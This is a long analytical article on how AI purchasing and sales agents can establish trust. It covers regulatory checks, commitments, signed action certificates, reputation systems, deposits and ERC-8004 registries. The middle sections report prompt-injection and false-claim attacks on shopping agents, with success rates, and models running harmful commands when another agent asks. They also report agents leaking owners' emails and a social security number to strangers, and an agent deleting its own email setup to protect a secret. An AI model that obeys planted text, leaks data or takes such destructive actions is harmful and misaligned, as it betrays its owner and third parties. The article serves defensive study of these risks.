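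The buyer's agent can consult several sources, but they may not be independent. If three databases each wrongly list 2% of parts as approved and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about a given part only 0.0008% of the time (0.02³). If all three copied the manufacturer's data sheet, that figure is 2%.

To stop the purchase, the software would have needed several facts from different parties:

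| Fact | Who can supply it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The market where the manufacturer will sell the finished product | The manufacturer | It may change its plans or name the wrong market |
| The approval that this market requires | The regulator, and whoever translates its rules into software | The translation may be wrong or out of date |
| Whether this part number has the approval | The regulator or a body that it has appointed | The register may contain errors |
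| Whether the approval is still valid | The same body, on the day of the order | It may withdraw the approval the next day |
| Whether the delivered parts match the part number | The supplier, or an inspector after delivery | Nobody can be sure when the agent places the order |

The first four facts would have been enough for the software to refuse the order. It would have looked up the part and the market and found no valid approval.

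This check is easiest to do in the manufacturer's own system, because the manufacturer knows where it plans to sell the product and the order broke the manufacturer's purchasing policy. If the system checks the order before it goes out, nobody has to prove to an outsider that the order follows the policy.

The supplier cannot do the check alone, because it knows the factory's address but not where the finished product will go. It could require the buyer's agent to sign a statement naming the market, and the supplier could then consult the regulator's register itself. A buyer that wants to keep its market secret could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the part appears on the signed list of one of several regulators, without revealing which one. The supplier would still have to decide which regulators' lists to accept. Either way, a buyer that lies about its market passes the check, although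 a signed statement would be useful evidence against it later.

### "Reasonable" rules and conflicting laws

Contracts and laws often use terms such as "reasonable" that leave room for judgement. Suppose the supplier must deliver "within a reasonable time", and a programmer translates this as ten days. If the parts arrive on day 11 because of a port strike, the software reports a breach, while a court might consider the delay reasonable. If the supplier has the parts in stock, knows that the factory is at a standstill and still waits until day ten, the software reports no breach, although a court might find one.

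Schneider writes that software engineers usually check a formal version of an informal requirement by deriving its consequences or trying it out on different scenarios, and looking for results that conflict with what they intended. This would reveal the problem with the port strike if somebody thought to test that case. It would not produce a complete definition of "reasonable", because people can disagree about a case even when they know all the facts.

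The parties can agree on a number in advance and accept that it will sometimes give a harsh result. They can also leave doubtful cases to an arbitrator or a language model. A proof could then show that the chosen judge called the delay reasonable, but the parties would have to trust the judge, much as they trust an oracle to supply a fact.

Rules can also contradict one another. Suppose the supplier's country requires sellers to record the final customer for every regulated component, but the manufacturer's country forbids the manufacturer from revealing who that customer is. The supplier's monitor rejects any order without the customer's name, and the manufacturer's monitor blocks any order that includes it. Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once. In this case, no order can go through. Better verification would not resolve the conflict, because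 both monitors are working correctly. Somebody has to decide which law takes priority, or the companies have to arrange the deal differently.

*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes TrustTrack, a protocol for work that crosses borders, including legal work under conflicting regulations. Each agent publishes a signed policy that states the limits on its behaviour, and a blockchain stores the policy's hash so that nobody can change the policy unnoticed. The agent then signs a log of its actions that includes a reference to the policy. Outsiders can compare the log with the policy without asking a central authority.

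This comparison shows whether the logged actions followed the policy that the agent declared, but not whether that policy was the right one, for example whether it included the approval rules of the destination market. The agent also writes the log itself, so although its signature and the blockchain make later changes visible, they do not reveal actions it never logged. Li presents TrustTrack as a vision and a blueprint, so there are no test results.

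### What the agents mean by their messages

If the supplier's agent states that a part is in stock, the buyer's agent needs a definition of what this message means and what would count as misusing it. Researchers tried to standardise such messages long before language models. KQML, which came out of a US defence research programme in the late 1980s, has message types for telling another agent a fact, asking a question or finding a service.

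Most definitions of these languages were based on theories of human speech and described messages in terms of beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent must believe what it tells another agent. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) asked whether an independent observer could determine that an agent follows such a definition. An observer can easily check that a message has the right format, but cannot tell from the message "the part is in stock" whether the agent believes it. A later article, *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming*, reports that several researchers had also concluded that it is in general impossible to determine whether a program uses messages correctly if their meaning depends on mental states.

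The words "in general" allow for special cases. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) applied model checking, which automatically verifies properties of systems with a finite number of states, to agents written in a programming language that represents beliefs and intentions explicitly. A supplier would not normally give a stranger its agent's source code. Even if it did, a language model has no agreed list of beliefs for a checker to read.

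Singh (1998) argued that researchers should turn their attention from what goes on inside individual agents to the social interaction between them. Under this approach, a message can create a public commitment that others can follow without knowing what either agent believes. Researchers often write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, promise). For the purchase, the debtor would be the supplier and the creditor the manufacturer. The condition would be payment of €12,000 by 1 November, and the promise would be delivery of 400 approved components by 15 November. The commitment could go through the following stages:

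- **Created.** The supplier's agent signs the commitment and sends it. The supplier does not have to deliver anything yet.
- **Expired.** If the manufacturer does not pay by 1 November, the commitment lapses.
- **Detached.** If the manufacturer pays in time, the condition falls away and the supplier owes the components unconditionally.
- **Discharged.** The supplier delivers by 15 November.
- **Violated.** The supplier does not deliver by that date.

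The manufacturer can also release the supplier from its commitment or transfer its claim to another company. The supplier can pass the job to a different supplier if the rules allow it. If the supplier cancels, the rules can create a new commitment, such as refunding the payment within 14 days.

An observer with the signed messages and the payment and delivery records can work out which stage the commitment has reached. The supplier owes the 400 parts whether or not its agent believed they were in stock. Without a delivery deadline, the commitment could stay in the "detached" stage forever, and no one could show a violation.

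If the two sides define "approved" differently, they will disagree about whether the supplier has kept its commitment. The signed commitment could prevent this by naming the market and the regulator's register to be used. The observer would then have to rely on that register and on someone's report of what was in the boxes.

### Proof-Carrying Agent Actions

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, adapts the idea behind proof-carrying code to companies that run AI agents on several platforms. The same action can look different on each of them. One agent may publish data by typing a command, while another uses a tool provided by a hosted service. Wang proposes a certificate with the same structure for every important action, whatever platform the agent runs on. It has five parts:

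- an "envelope" that describes the action, the agent, the authority behind it and where its effects will be felt, for example on a public website or in someone's personal account;
- receipts for the checks that the platform carried out;
- receipts for decisions by human reviewers;
- the material needed to reconstruct the decision later;
- hashes, attestations or other evidence that nobody has changed the record.

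The software builds the certificate in five steps. It decides whether the agent may take the action, opens a record, stores the assumptions behind the action, waits for human approval if the policy requires it, and records the outcome. It also builds a certificate for each action it blocks.

In the purchase, the third step would probably have recorded the assumption, based on the catalogue, that the part was approved. This record would have helped the auditors find the mistake, but it would have stopped the order only if the manufacturer's policy also required somebody to verify the assumption or approve the order.

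"Proof" has a weaker meaning here than in Necula and Lee's work. To check a certificate, the software repeats the risk assessment from the stored data and looks for missing evidence, changes to the policy and differences in the result. This can show that the company applied its own policy to the facts in its own record, but it does not prove from formal rules that the action was lawful.

The certificate also records whether the software could hold an action until a person approved it or only received a report afterwards, which depends on the platform. A supplier that sees "approved by a human" would want to know which applied, because approval given after a payment cannot prevent it.

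Wang tested the system on 24 scenarios, running each on four types of platform, for a total of 96 cases. In each case, the software had to choose whether to allow the action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. It made the intended choice in all 96. A set of fixed rules did so in 58.3% of cases, and a method based on a single risk score in 37.5%. The fixed rules caught every severe case, but only 40% of the actions they blocked should have been blocked, so the new system's advantage over them was mainly in telling cases apart.

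Wang then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell to 87.5% without the information about where an action's effects would be felt, and to 91.7% without the information about whether approval could stop the action. Removing the integrity evidence left the decisions unchanged, but the records no longer had stable fingerprints.

These results are weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. The 96 cases are variations on only 24 scenarios. The drops in accuracy correspond to 12 and 8 cases, which could come from as few as three and two scenarios respectively. The scenarios come from an internal benchmark maintained alongside the software. Wang withholds them, along with the exact thresholds and some of the decision rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge whether the scenarios favoured the system.

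Wang acknowledges several of these limits. The perfect score does not mean the problem is solved, and the paper does not claim that third parties can verify every action. Platforms differ in how much they let the software see and control. On average, the software received only about half of the receipts it expected, partly because some platforms in the test only report what has already happened. Wang leaves stronger cryptographic verification for future work.

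The main difficulty for two strangers is that one of them controls the record. Under Wang's design, the governance system of the company that runs the agent keeps final authority over a certificate. The manufacturer's staff could use the certificate to check on their own agents across several platforms, but a supplier that received it with the order would rely on the manufacturer's account of its own conduct. If the manufacturer entered false information before the software computed the hash, the hash would still match.

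## How language-model agents judge requests from strangers

None of the checks so far covers how the agent came to place the order. Suppose the manufacturer's agent finds two suitable components, both approved for the destination market. One supplier charges €30 and another charges €37. The second supplier's product description says that the €30 part has been discontinued. The agent accepts this false claim and orders 400 of the €37 part, so the manufacturer pays €2,800 more than it had to. The order still passes every check, because the agent's key is genuine, its delegation chain is valid, it runs the approved software, the part is lawful, and the €14,800 total is under the €15,000 limit.

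An honest supplier also cannot tell when a third party's web page has misled the buyer's agent, because the order still arrives with valid signatures and the supplier cannot see what the agent read beforehand. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents. They concluded that valid signatures on AP2 mandates do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

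### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its principal's instructions, the other party's messages, and any web pages it has opened as text in the same input, whereas a conventional program keeps its instructions apart from the data it works on. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the model may therefore mistake outside text for an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately exploits this weakness, either by writing to the agent directly or by hiding text in a document or product listing that the agent will read later. Developers train models to ignore such text, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

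The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a similar problem with a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had no way to determine whose authority it was using.

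The supplier's agent is a deputy too. It may be able to read customer records, grant discounts and release stock. A stranger's agent can do none of this, but it can message the supplier's agent.

Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of typing its name, and the compiler would use the user's authority for that file and its own for the statistics. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) applies the same idea to AP2. In AP2's sample software, the shopping agent looks up a user's payment methods by sending an email address to a wallet service. Louck and colleagues wrote product descriptions containing instructions to look up another customer as well. With the small Gemini model that the sample agents use by default, this worked in 90% of 50 scenarios. In their repaired version, the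 agent sends only a session number, which the wallet service uses to identify the logged-in customer, so the agent can no longer name anyone else, whatever it has read.

This remedy does not help with the €37 part. The manufacturer wanted its agent to choose a supplier, so the agent used exactly the authority it was meant to have.

### Requests from other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would run a harmful program on their host computer. The request came from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent in the same system. For each route, they wrote six versions of the request and tried each up to three times. Seventeen models ran the program at least once for a user, 15 after reading a document, and all 18 for another agent. They concluded that models that refuse a request from a person will carry it out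 for another agent.

That conclusion needs some qualification. A model counted as vulnerable if it failed once in up to 18 attempts, and only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused every request from a user. The detailed results give a better comparison. On average, the models ran the program for about three quarters of the versions when a user sent them and about four fifths when an agent did, which is a small difference. It was much larger for some of the more cautious models:

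| Model | Versions obeyed from a user | Versions obeyed from another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The sending agent was also more like a colleague than a stranger. The receiving agent's only job was to complete operations for other agents, and its instructions said that they would call on it to do so. A supplier's agent would not normally have such instructions about an unknown buyer. The experiment therefore shows that a cautious model may become less careful when its role is to serve the sender, but not how it would treat an unknown company's agent.

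Whether an agent obeyed another agent also depended on its tools. In a follow-up with three of the models, the agents had only a tool for testing network connections. All three still ran the harmful command when it came from a user or a document, but none did when another agent passed it on, because the receiving agent kept only the network address. With a more flexible file-search tool, all three obeyed the other agent again.

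These models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date. Some newer models are much better at ignoring instructions in outside text. When Louck and colleagues put an instruction to favour one product into a listing, recent Claude Opus models followed it in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models followed it in 52.2% and 58.9%. This test used product listings, so it does not show whether newer models still trust another agent more than a person.

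### Requests from people other than the owner

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, stored files and the ability to run commands, and other people could write to it by email or chat.

The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked if it did not look harmful, even when it was of no use to the owner. One researcher invented an urgent reason for needing some emails, and an agent gave him a list of 124, most of which had nothing to do with him. It then sent him the full text of nine. In another test, an agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole message. The agents refused some requests. One would not arrange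 a meeting between a stranger and its owner, but it gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures occur and did not estimate how often. They gave the agents unusually broad access and ran them on early-stage software. A more careful set-up would have prevented some of the failures. For example, an agent that answers customers does not need access to its owner's mailbox.

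A rule to obey only the owner would have prevented more of them, but a supplier cannot use it, because its agent exists to deal with other people. The agent has to decide which requests a stranger is entitled to make. It should tell any buyer the price of a component, but not what a competitor paid. The supplier can write rules for these two cases, but it will not anticipate every request.

### False claims by sellers

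*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study how agents choose between sellers. Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 invented restaurants or building contractors. The researchers ran each experiment five times. Some sellers claimed awards they had not won, made up customer numbers, or spread rumours of food poisoning at their competitors. Others tried prompt injection. When Microsoft announced the project, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics, while prompt injection diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest seller.

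A seller could also gain an advantage without lying. The agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These are 2025 models too, and their developers have since released newer ones.

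*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports the first test of prompt injection against AP2. The test was small. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash had a single task, buying basketball shoes, and ran 10 times under each condition. Instructions hidden in a product description put that product first in all 10 runs. In another 10 runs, a malicious user obtained someone else's data twice.

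Louck and colleagues tested many more models in September 2026 and added a kind of attack that contains no instruction. The seller states something false, such as that a more expensive product has replaced the cheaper one, which is no longer available. The researchers used one set of 90 scenarios and a separate set of 32. The table shows how often the agent acted on the false claim.

| Model | 90 scenarios | 32 scenarios |
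|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 0% |

Across all 27 models that Louck and colleagues tested on the smaller set, the rate was 71.8%. Kimi K3 was the only other model that resisted almost completely, at 3.1%. A model that usually ignores planted instructions can still act on false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the planted instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on the false claim in 9 of 32. The two sets used different scenarios, so this comparison is only approximate.

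Filters may also miss text that the agent finds for itself. When Louck and colleagues pasted a false claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so when the page left out the claim.

The researchers reworded some attacks until they worked well. The wallet attack's success rate, for instance, rose from 32% to 60% to 90% over three rounds. The figures therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve, and an ordinary dishonest listing would probably succeed less often. The low rate for Claude Opus 5 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 6.5%. If the true rate is 1.2%, a seller whose listing reaches 1,000 such agents would still mislead about 12 of them.

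Believing a seller is sometimes reasonable, because products do get discontinued and the seller is often the first to know. An agent that rejected every such claim would be of little use. Claude Opus 5 usually treated the claim as something to check. It asked the merchant whether the product was available, suggested a third option, or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. In the purchase, the manufacturer's agent could have sent the first supplier one message asking whether it still sold the €30 part.

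The supplier could use attestation to learn which model the buyer's agent uses, then check published test results for some idea of how easily other people's text can mislead that model. These results would be a rough guide at best, since the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 33 percentage points between the two sets of scenarios, while the rate for GPT-5.5 fell by 13.

### Giving the decision to fixed code

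If models are this unreliable, designers could let conventional software make the important decisions. AP2 partly does this. Its security document, which Louck and colleagues quote, calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", so AP2 relies on limits that software checks when the agent tries to pay. Louck and colleagues found that these limits work well for what they cover. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 payments that attackers had redirected, and a cap at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. But AP2's sample agent for purchases that a user confirms in person sets no such limits.

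Louck and colleagues also wrote checks that compare the signed order with the listing the agent saw. These checks rejected none of the 68 orders that resulted from false claims, because each order was for a listed product at its listed price. Another rule requires the user to confirm whenever the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest match. It caught all 68, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases in which the agent chose a more expensive product and the user had stated no budget. The rule treats a stated budget as permission to spend up to that amount, so it would not flag the €14,800 order, and a seller that guesses the manufacturer's budget can set its price just below it.

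CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further and controls how information moves through the agent. For the purchase, it would work roughly as follows:

1. One model sees only the manufacturer's request. It writes a short program that fetches the listings, picks the cheapest approved part and orders 400.
2. A second model reads the listings and extracts the prices and other details. It has no tools, so it cannot order or send anything.
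3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the data and its origin against a written policy.

The program depends only on the request, so nothing in the text of the listings can add a step to it. A hidden instruction to email the spending limit to the seller would have no effect, because the program contains no such step. The policy can also restrict which data each step may use. If it requires the approval status to come from the regulator's register, the interpreter will reject a status from the seller's catalogue, which would have stopped the original purchase.

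The protection depends on the interpreter and the policies, so it works even if attackers can fool both models. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the programs are written in a subset of Python, which makes them hard to analyse in advance and weakens the guarantees about where information can flow.

CaMeL completes moderately fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. In its designers' tests on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. CaMeL has more difficulty with tasks in which the agent must read something before choosing its next step. Negotiation is one example, because the other side's reply may require a step that nobody planned. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

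CaMeL cannot determine whether a seller's statement is true. In the case of the €37 part, the second model would correctly extract the statement that the cheaper part is no longer available, and the program would correctly remove that part from the comparison. A policy could require the information to come from the company that sells the €30 part. But if that company wrongly says the part is in stock, there is probably no independent register that would show the error.

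### What the model's judgement adds

Suppose the supplier has accepted an order for the 400 regulated components, and the buyer's agent then asks it to send them to a warehouse in a third country and leave the final customer's name off the paperwork. The supplier has no rule against either request, so fixed code would let the order through. An experienced salesperson might still suspect that the buyer wants to get around export controls, and so might a language model, because its training data includes many descriptions of such schemes.

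Agents' judgement of requests from strangers is useful but inconsistent. In one trial, the premium version of Google's assistant flagged a false claim on a web page as a likely test of its resistance to prompt injection. It acted on the claim in 11 of the other 12 trials with the same page.

The supplier can use the model's judgement without depending on it by having its agent accept an order only when the fixed rules permit it and the model has no objection. An attacker who fools the model then still can't get an order accepted that the rules forbid. The supplier can still lose business if the model objects to honest customers, and a competitor might plant text to provoke such objections.

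The supplier also has to limit what the model can do when it objects. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent that had promised to keep a stranger's secret deleted its own email set-up to protect the secret. The message containing it was still on the mail server, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the email. An agent that can only hold an order and ask a member of staff would cause less damage.

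## Reputation and deposits in place of a prior relationship

Before a supplier gives credit to a new customer, it often asks other companies how that customer has behaved, and an agent could do the same. If 50 other suppliers have sold regulated components to the manufacturer and been paid, the supplier's agent has some reason to accept the order, even without having dealt with the manufacturer before. If nobody has dealt with the manufacturer, the agent can ask for a deposit that the manufacturer will lose if it cheats. The manufacturer can also ask the supplier for a deposit, and it has more reason to do so when it pays in advance.

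Neither method shows who the other party is or what software it runs. Both try to make cheating less profitable than honest trade.

### Why newcomers have to pay

A bad reputation deters cheating only if the cheat cannot easily get rid of it, and an agent can do so by generating a new key pair. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled the consequences for strangers who meet online.

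In each round of the model, players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each identifier. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives.

If players cannot change their identifiers, they can all cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. This stops working if new identifiers are free, because a cheat can take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to all stop cooperating after a single act of cheating. That would deter cheats, but one accidental click would end cooperation for the whole community.

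A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, even though those players sometimes cheat them. Each time, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 and the established player gets 2 instead of 1, so together they lose 1. If players usually stay for many rounds, established players need to cheat newcomers about half the time. A newcomer then loses about 1 on average, which cancels what a player gains by cheating and then changing its name.

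The total loss is modest. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the average player stays for ten rounds and earns about 9.5 instead of 10. But Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers have to accept this loss because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick found similar customs in real markets. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When strangers traded playing cards online, the one without a reputation had to send his card first. By the same custom, if the supplier had 300 good reviews and the manufacturer had none, the manufacturer would pay in advance and take the risk. If both are new, the custom doesn't determine who should go first.

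A market can also charge a fee for each new identifier, but a fee large enough to deter a rich company from cheating may keep out a small honest one. Douceur found a similar problem with computational puzzles.

Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person at most one special identifier for each community. People can still join under ordinary names, but others will distrust them. With a blind signature, the intermediary can sign an identifier without seeing it, so it knows that a person has an identifier but not which one. Such an intermediary is the kind of authority that Douceur's theorem requires.

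### Scores that false identities cannot raise

A cheat can also use new identities to give itself good ratings. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric reputation function can prevent this. A reputation function calculates scores from a network of ratings or past dealings. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and no participant has a special role.

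Suppose a supplier has the highest score in the network because 300 buyers have praised it. A cheat can generate enough keys to copy the whole network, including the supplier and its 300 buyers. A symmetric function must give the fake supplier the same score as the real one, because their links are identical. More reviews don't help, since the cheat can copy those too.

Some asymmetric functions resist such attacks. They calculate a score from the viewpoint of one participant, and Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which functions based on paths or flows through the network are Sybil-proof. Maximum flow is one example. Suppose the manufacturer wants to know whether it can safely pay the supplier €12,000 in advance:

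| Route | First link | Second link | The route can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through company P | The manufacturer trusts P for €10,000 | P trusts the supplier for €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Through company Q | The manufacturer trusts Q for €5,000 | Q trusts the supplier for €6,000 | €5,000 |

Each route can carry only as much as its weakest link, so the supplier's score is €13,000 and the payment is acceptable. A dishonest supplier could create a million false customers that each vouch for it with a billion euros, but its score would stay at €13,000, because the manufacturer has no link to these customers except through the supplier. To raise its score, the supplier could win more trust from P or from another company that the manufacturer trusts directly or indirectly. More trust from Q would not help, because the manufacturer trusts Q for only €5,000.

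A score of this kind therefore has to start from parties the verifier already trusts. As with SybilGuard, two strangers can use it only if existing relationships connect them. The score also depends on the verifier, so no single rating can serve everybody. For example, a second manufacturer that knows neither P nor Q may give the same supplier a score of zero.

Even a personal score can fail if participants can use it up. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied networks whose members do work for one another without payment, such as file-sharing networks. Members with higher scores get help first, so every false identity with a good score is valuable because it can receive work. In a search engine, by contrast, a website's owner cares only about that site's rank, not about the false pages that link to it.

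Seuken and Parkes proved that a cheat can exploit any scoring method that meets four conditions: it treats unknown members alike, it ignores members with no links, a single favourable report can raise a stranger's score, and members cannot gain by misreporting their dealings with others. The attack works as follows:

1. The cheat does some real work for another member, who then gives weight to its reports.
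2. It creates a false identity and reports that this identity has worked for it.
3. The other member cannot tell this report from a true report about a real stranger, so it raises the false identity's score and does work for it.
4. When the false identity has used up its score, the cheat creates another one. It never has to do any more work.

The result depends on how the attacker's gain is defined. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) showed in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that it does not hold under more rigorous definitions. They also proposed a minimal set of requirements under which a reputation mechanism can resist the most profitable attacks.

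A dishonest supplier with a score of €13,000 could create nine more identities and vouch for each of them. Maximum flow would give each of the ten identities a score of €13,000, no higher than the original, because the same routes lead to all of them. If the manufacturer placed a €12,000 order with each identity and checked the orders separately, all ten would pass because each check would count the same €13,000 in full, and the manufacturer could lose €120,000.

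### How large a deposit has to be

A supplier that nobody knows can still put down money. Suppose it pays a deposit *B* into an account that it cannot touch until the deal is complete. Cheating brings it a gain *g*, and with probability *p* someone detects this and takes the whole deposit. Its average profit from cheating is then *g* − *pB*, so the deposit deters a supplier that cares only about average profit if

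*pB* > *g*.

In a prepaid sale, the supplier could keep the €12,000 and send nothing, or send worthless parts. If it expects to lose the deposit in one case out of four, *B* must exceed €12,000 / 0.25 = €48,000, or four times the price. With better detection, at *p* = 0.9, a deposit of about €13,400 is enough. If a supplier that is caught must also repay the €12,000, the condition becomes *p*(*B* + *g*) > *g*, and at *p* = 0.25 the deposit only has to exceed €36,000.

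Deposits are less wasteful than entry fees because honest suppliers get them back, but tying up €48,000 for 30 days still costs about €316 at an interest rate of 8% a year. If 1% of honest suppliers wrongly lose their deposits, those mistakes cost more, an average of €480 per order, or 4% of the price.

The calculation changes if one deposit covers several deals. Suppose the supplier cheats ten customers at once, each paying €12,000, and gains €120,000. If each customer independently has a 25% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The deposit must therefore exceed €120,000 / 0.944, or about €127,000.

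A supplier with ten customers and a deposit of €50,000 would lose €500 on average by cheating one of them, but would gain about €73,000 by cheating all ten. Each customer would consider the deposit large enough if that customer looked only at its own order. The buyer's agent therefore needs to know the supplier's total exposure, which a dishonest supplier has an incentive to understate.

The €127,000 figure also assumes that each customer's chance of detecting fraud is independent of the others'. If all ten customers rely on the same inspector, who will either notice the fraud everywhere or miss it everywhere, the deposit must exceed €480,000. Ten separate deposits of €48,000 would tie up the same amount, but no customer would have to ask about the others. Alternatively, whoever holds the deposit can set part of it aside for each deal and refuse new deals once nothing is left. A program on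 a blockchain could keep track of this.

### Who decides that someone cheated

Friedman and Resnick saw an advantage in entry fees over deposits, because a deposit requires a central authority to decide whether its owner has misbehaved. Software can sometimes make this decision. If the supplier promised every buyer the same prices and then signed two different price lists for the same day, a program can compare the lists, verify the signatures and take the deposit. It can also rerun a disputed calculation. But in the purchase, somebody would have to open the box of components to check them, which a program cannot do.

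The companies cannot safely leave this decision to either side. If the manufacturer decides and receives the deposit, it can gain €48,000 from a €12,000 order by making a false complaint. Destroying the deposit would remove that incentive, but the manufacturer could still demand a discount for not complaining. If the supplier decides, the deposit deters nothing. The companies therefore need an arbitrator that both accept, and *p* depends on how often the arbitrator discovers the truth.

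Reviews have a similar weakness, because each is one person's judgment of whether somebody behaved well. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative comments when they were justified, apparently because many feared getting one in return.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agents, is meant to help strangers judge one another without a central intermediary. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has three registries, each of which exists once on every participating blockchain:

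- The identity registry creates a token for each agent, with a link to a file that describes the agent and its services. The owner can transfer the token, so an agent's record may partly reflect how a previous owner behaved.
- The reputation registry stores reviews. A review contains a number, up to two labels that say what the number measures, and optionally a link to evidence such as a payment. Anyone can review an agent except its registered owner and operators.
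- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeated runs, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestations.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all records in the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of the three main networks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
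|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

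More than 170,000 agents had registered in under four months, but most were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but more than 49,000 registrations, nearly all on that chain, used the same template about a trading agent. The abstract describes the agents in the table's second row as having a "live" service endpoint, but the measurement showed only that their files listed one, so the share of working agents may be lower still.

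Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found much the same among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, which their owners registered in less than eight hours. Only 2,144 agents had a link, and only 72 of those links led to a readable description. One address wrote 65.8% of the reviews.

A placeholder is not necessarily fraudulent, since people also reserve web addresses that they do not use yet. A large owner may not run all its agents, either. Xiong and colleagues traced 6,975 registrations on Base to an account linked to one platform, which had passed nearly all of them on to different addresses. Still, the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents a buyer could deal with.

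### What the reviews are worth

Xiong and colleagues tested whether an agent's average score could measure trust. They set four conditions, and the registry met none of them.

**The scores should be comparable.** The standard lets reviewers enter almost any number under any label. Under the same label, some use a scale from 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. On Base, 730 entries record an agent's revenue, with values up to about 5,000. An average of such numbers has no clear meaning.

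**A few reviews should not be able to change the score arbitrarily.** If an agent has *n* reviews with a mean of *m*, an attacker can move the mean to any target *τ* with one review of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, with a mean score of 99.9. A single review of about −155,000, which the registry would accept, would reduce that mean to zero.

Limiting reviews to the range from 0 to 100 would block this trick. The attacker could still raise the mean of *n* reviews from *m* to at least *τ* by adding *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*) perfect reviews, rounded up. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. Most agents have so few reviews that the median agent needs only one perfect review.

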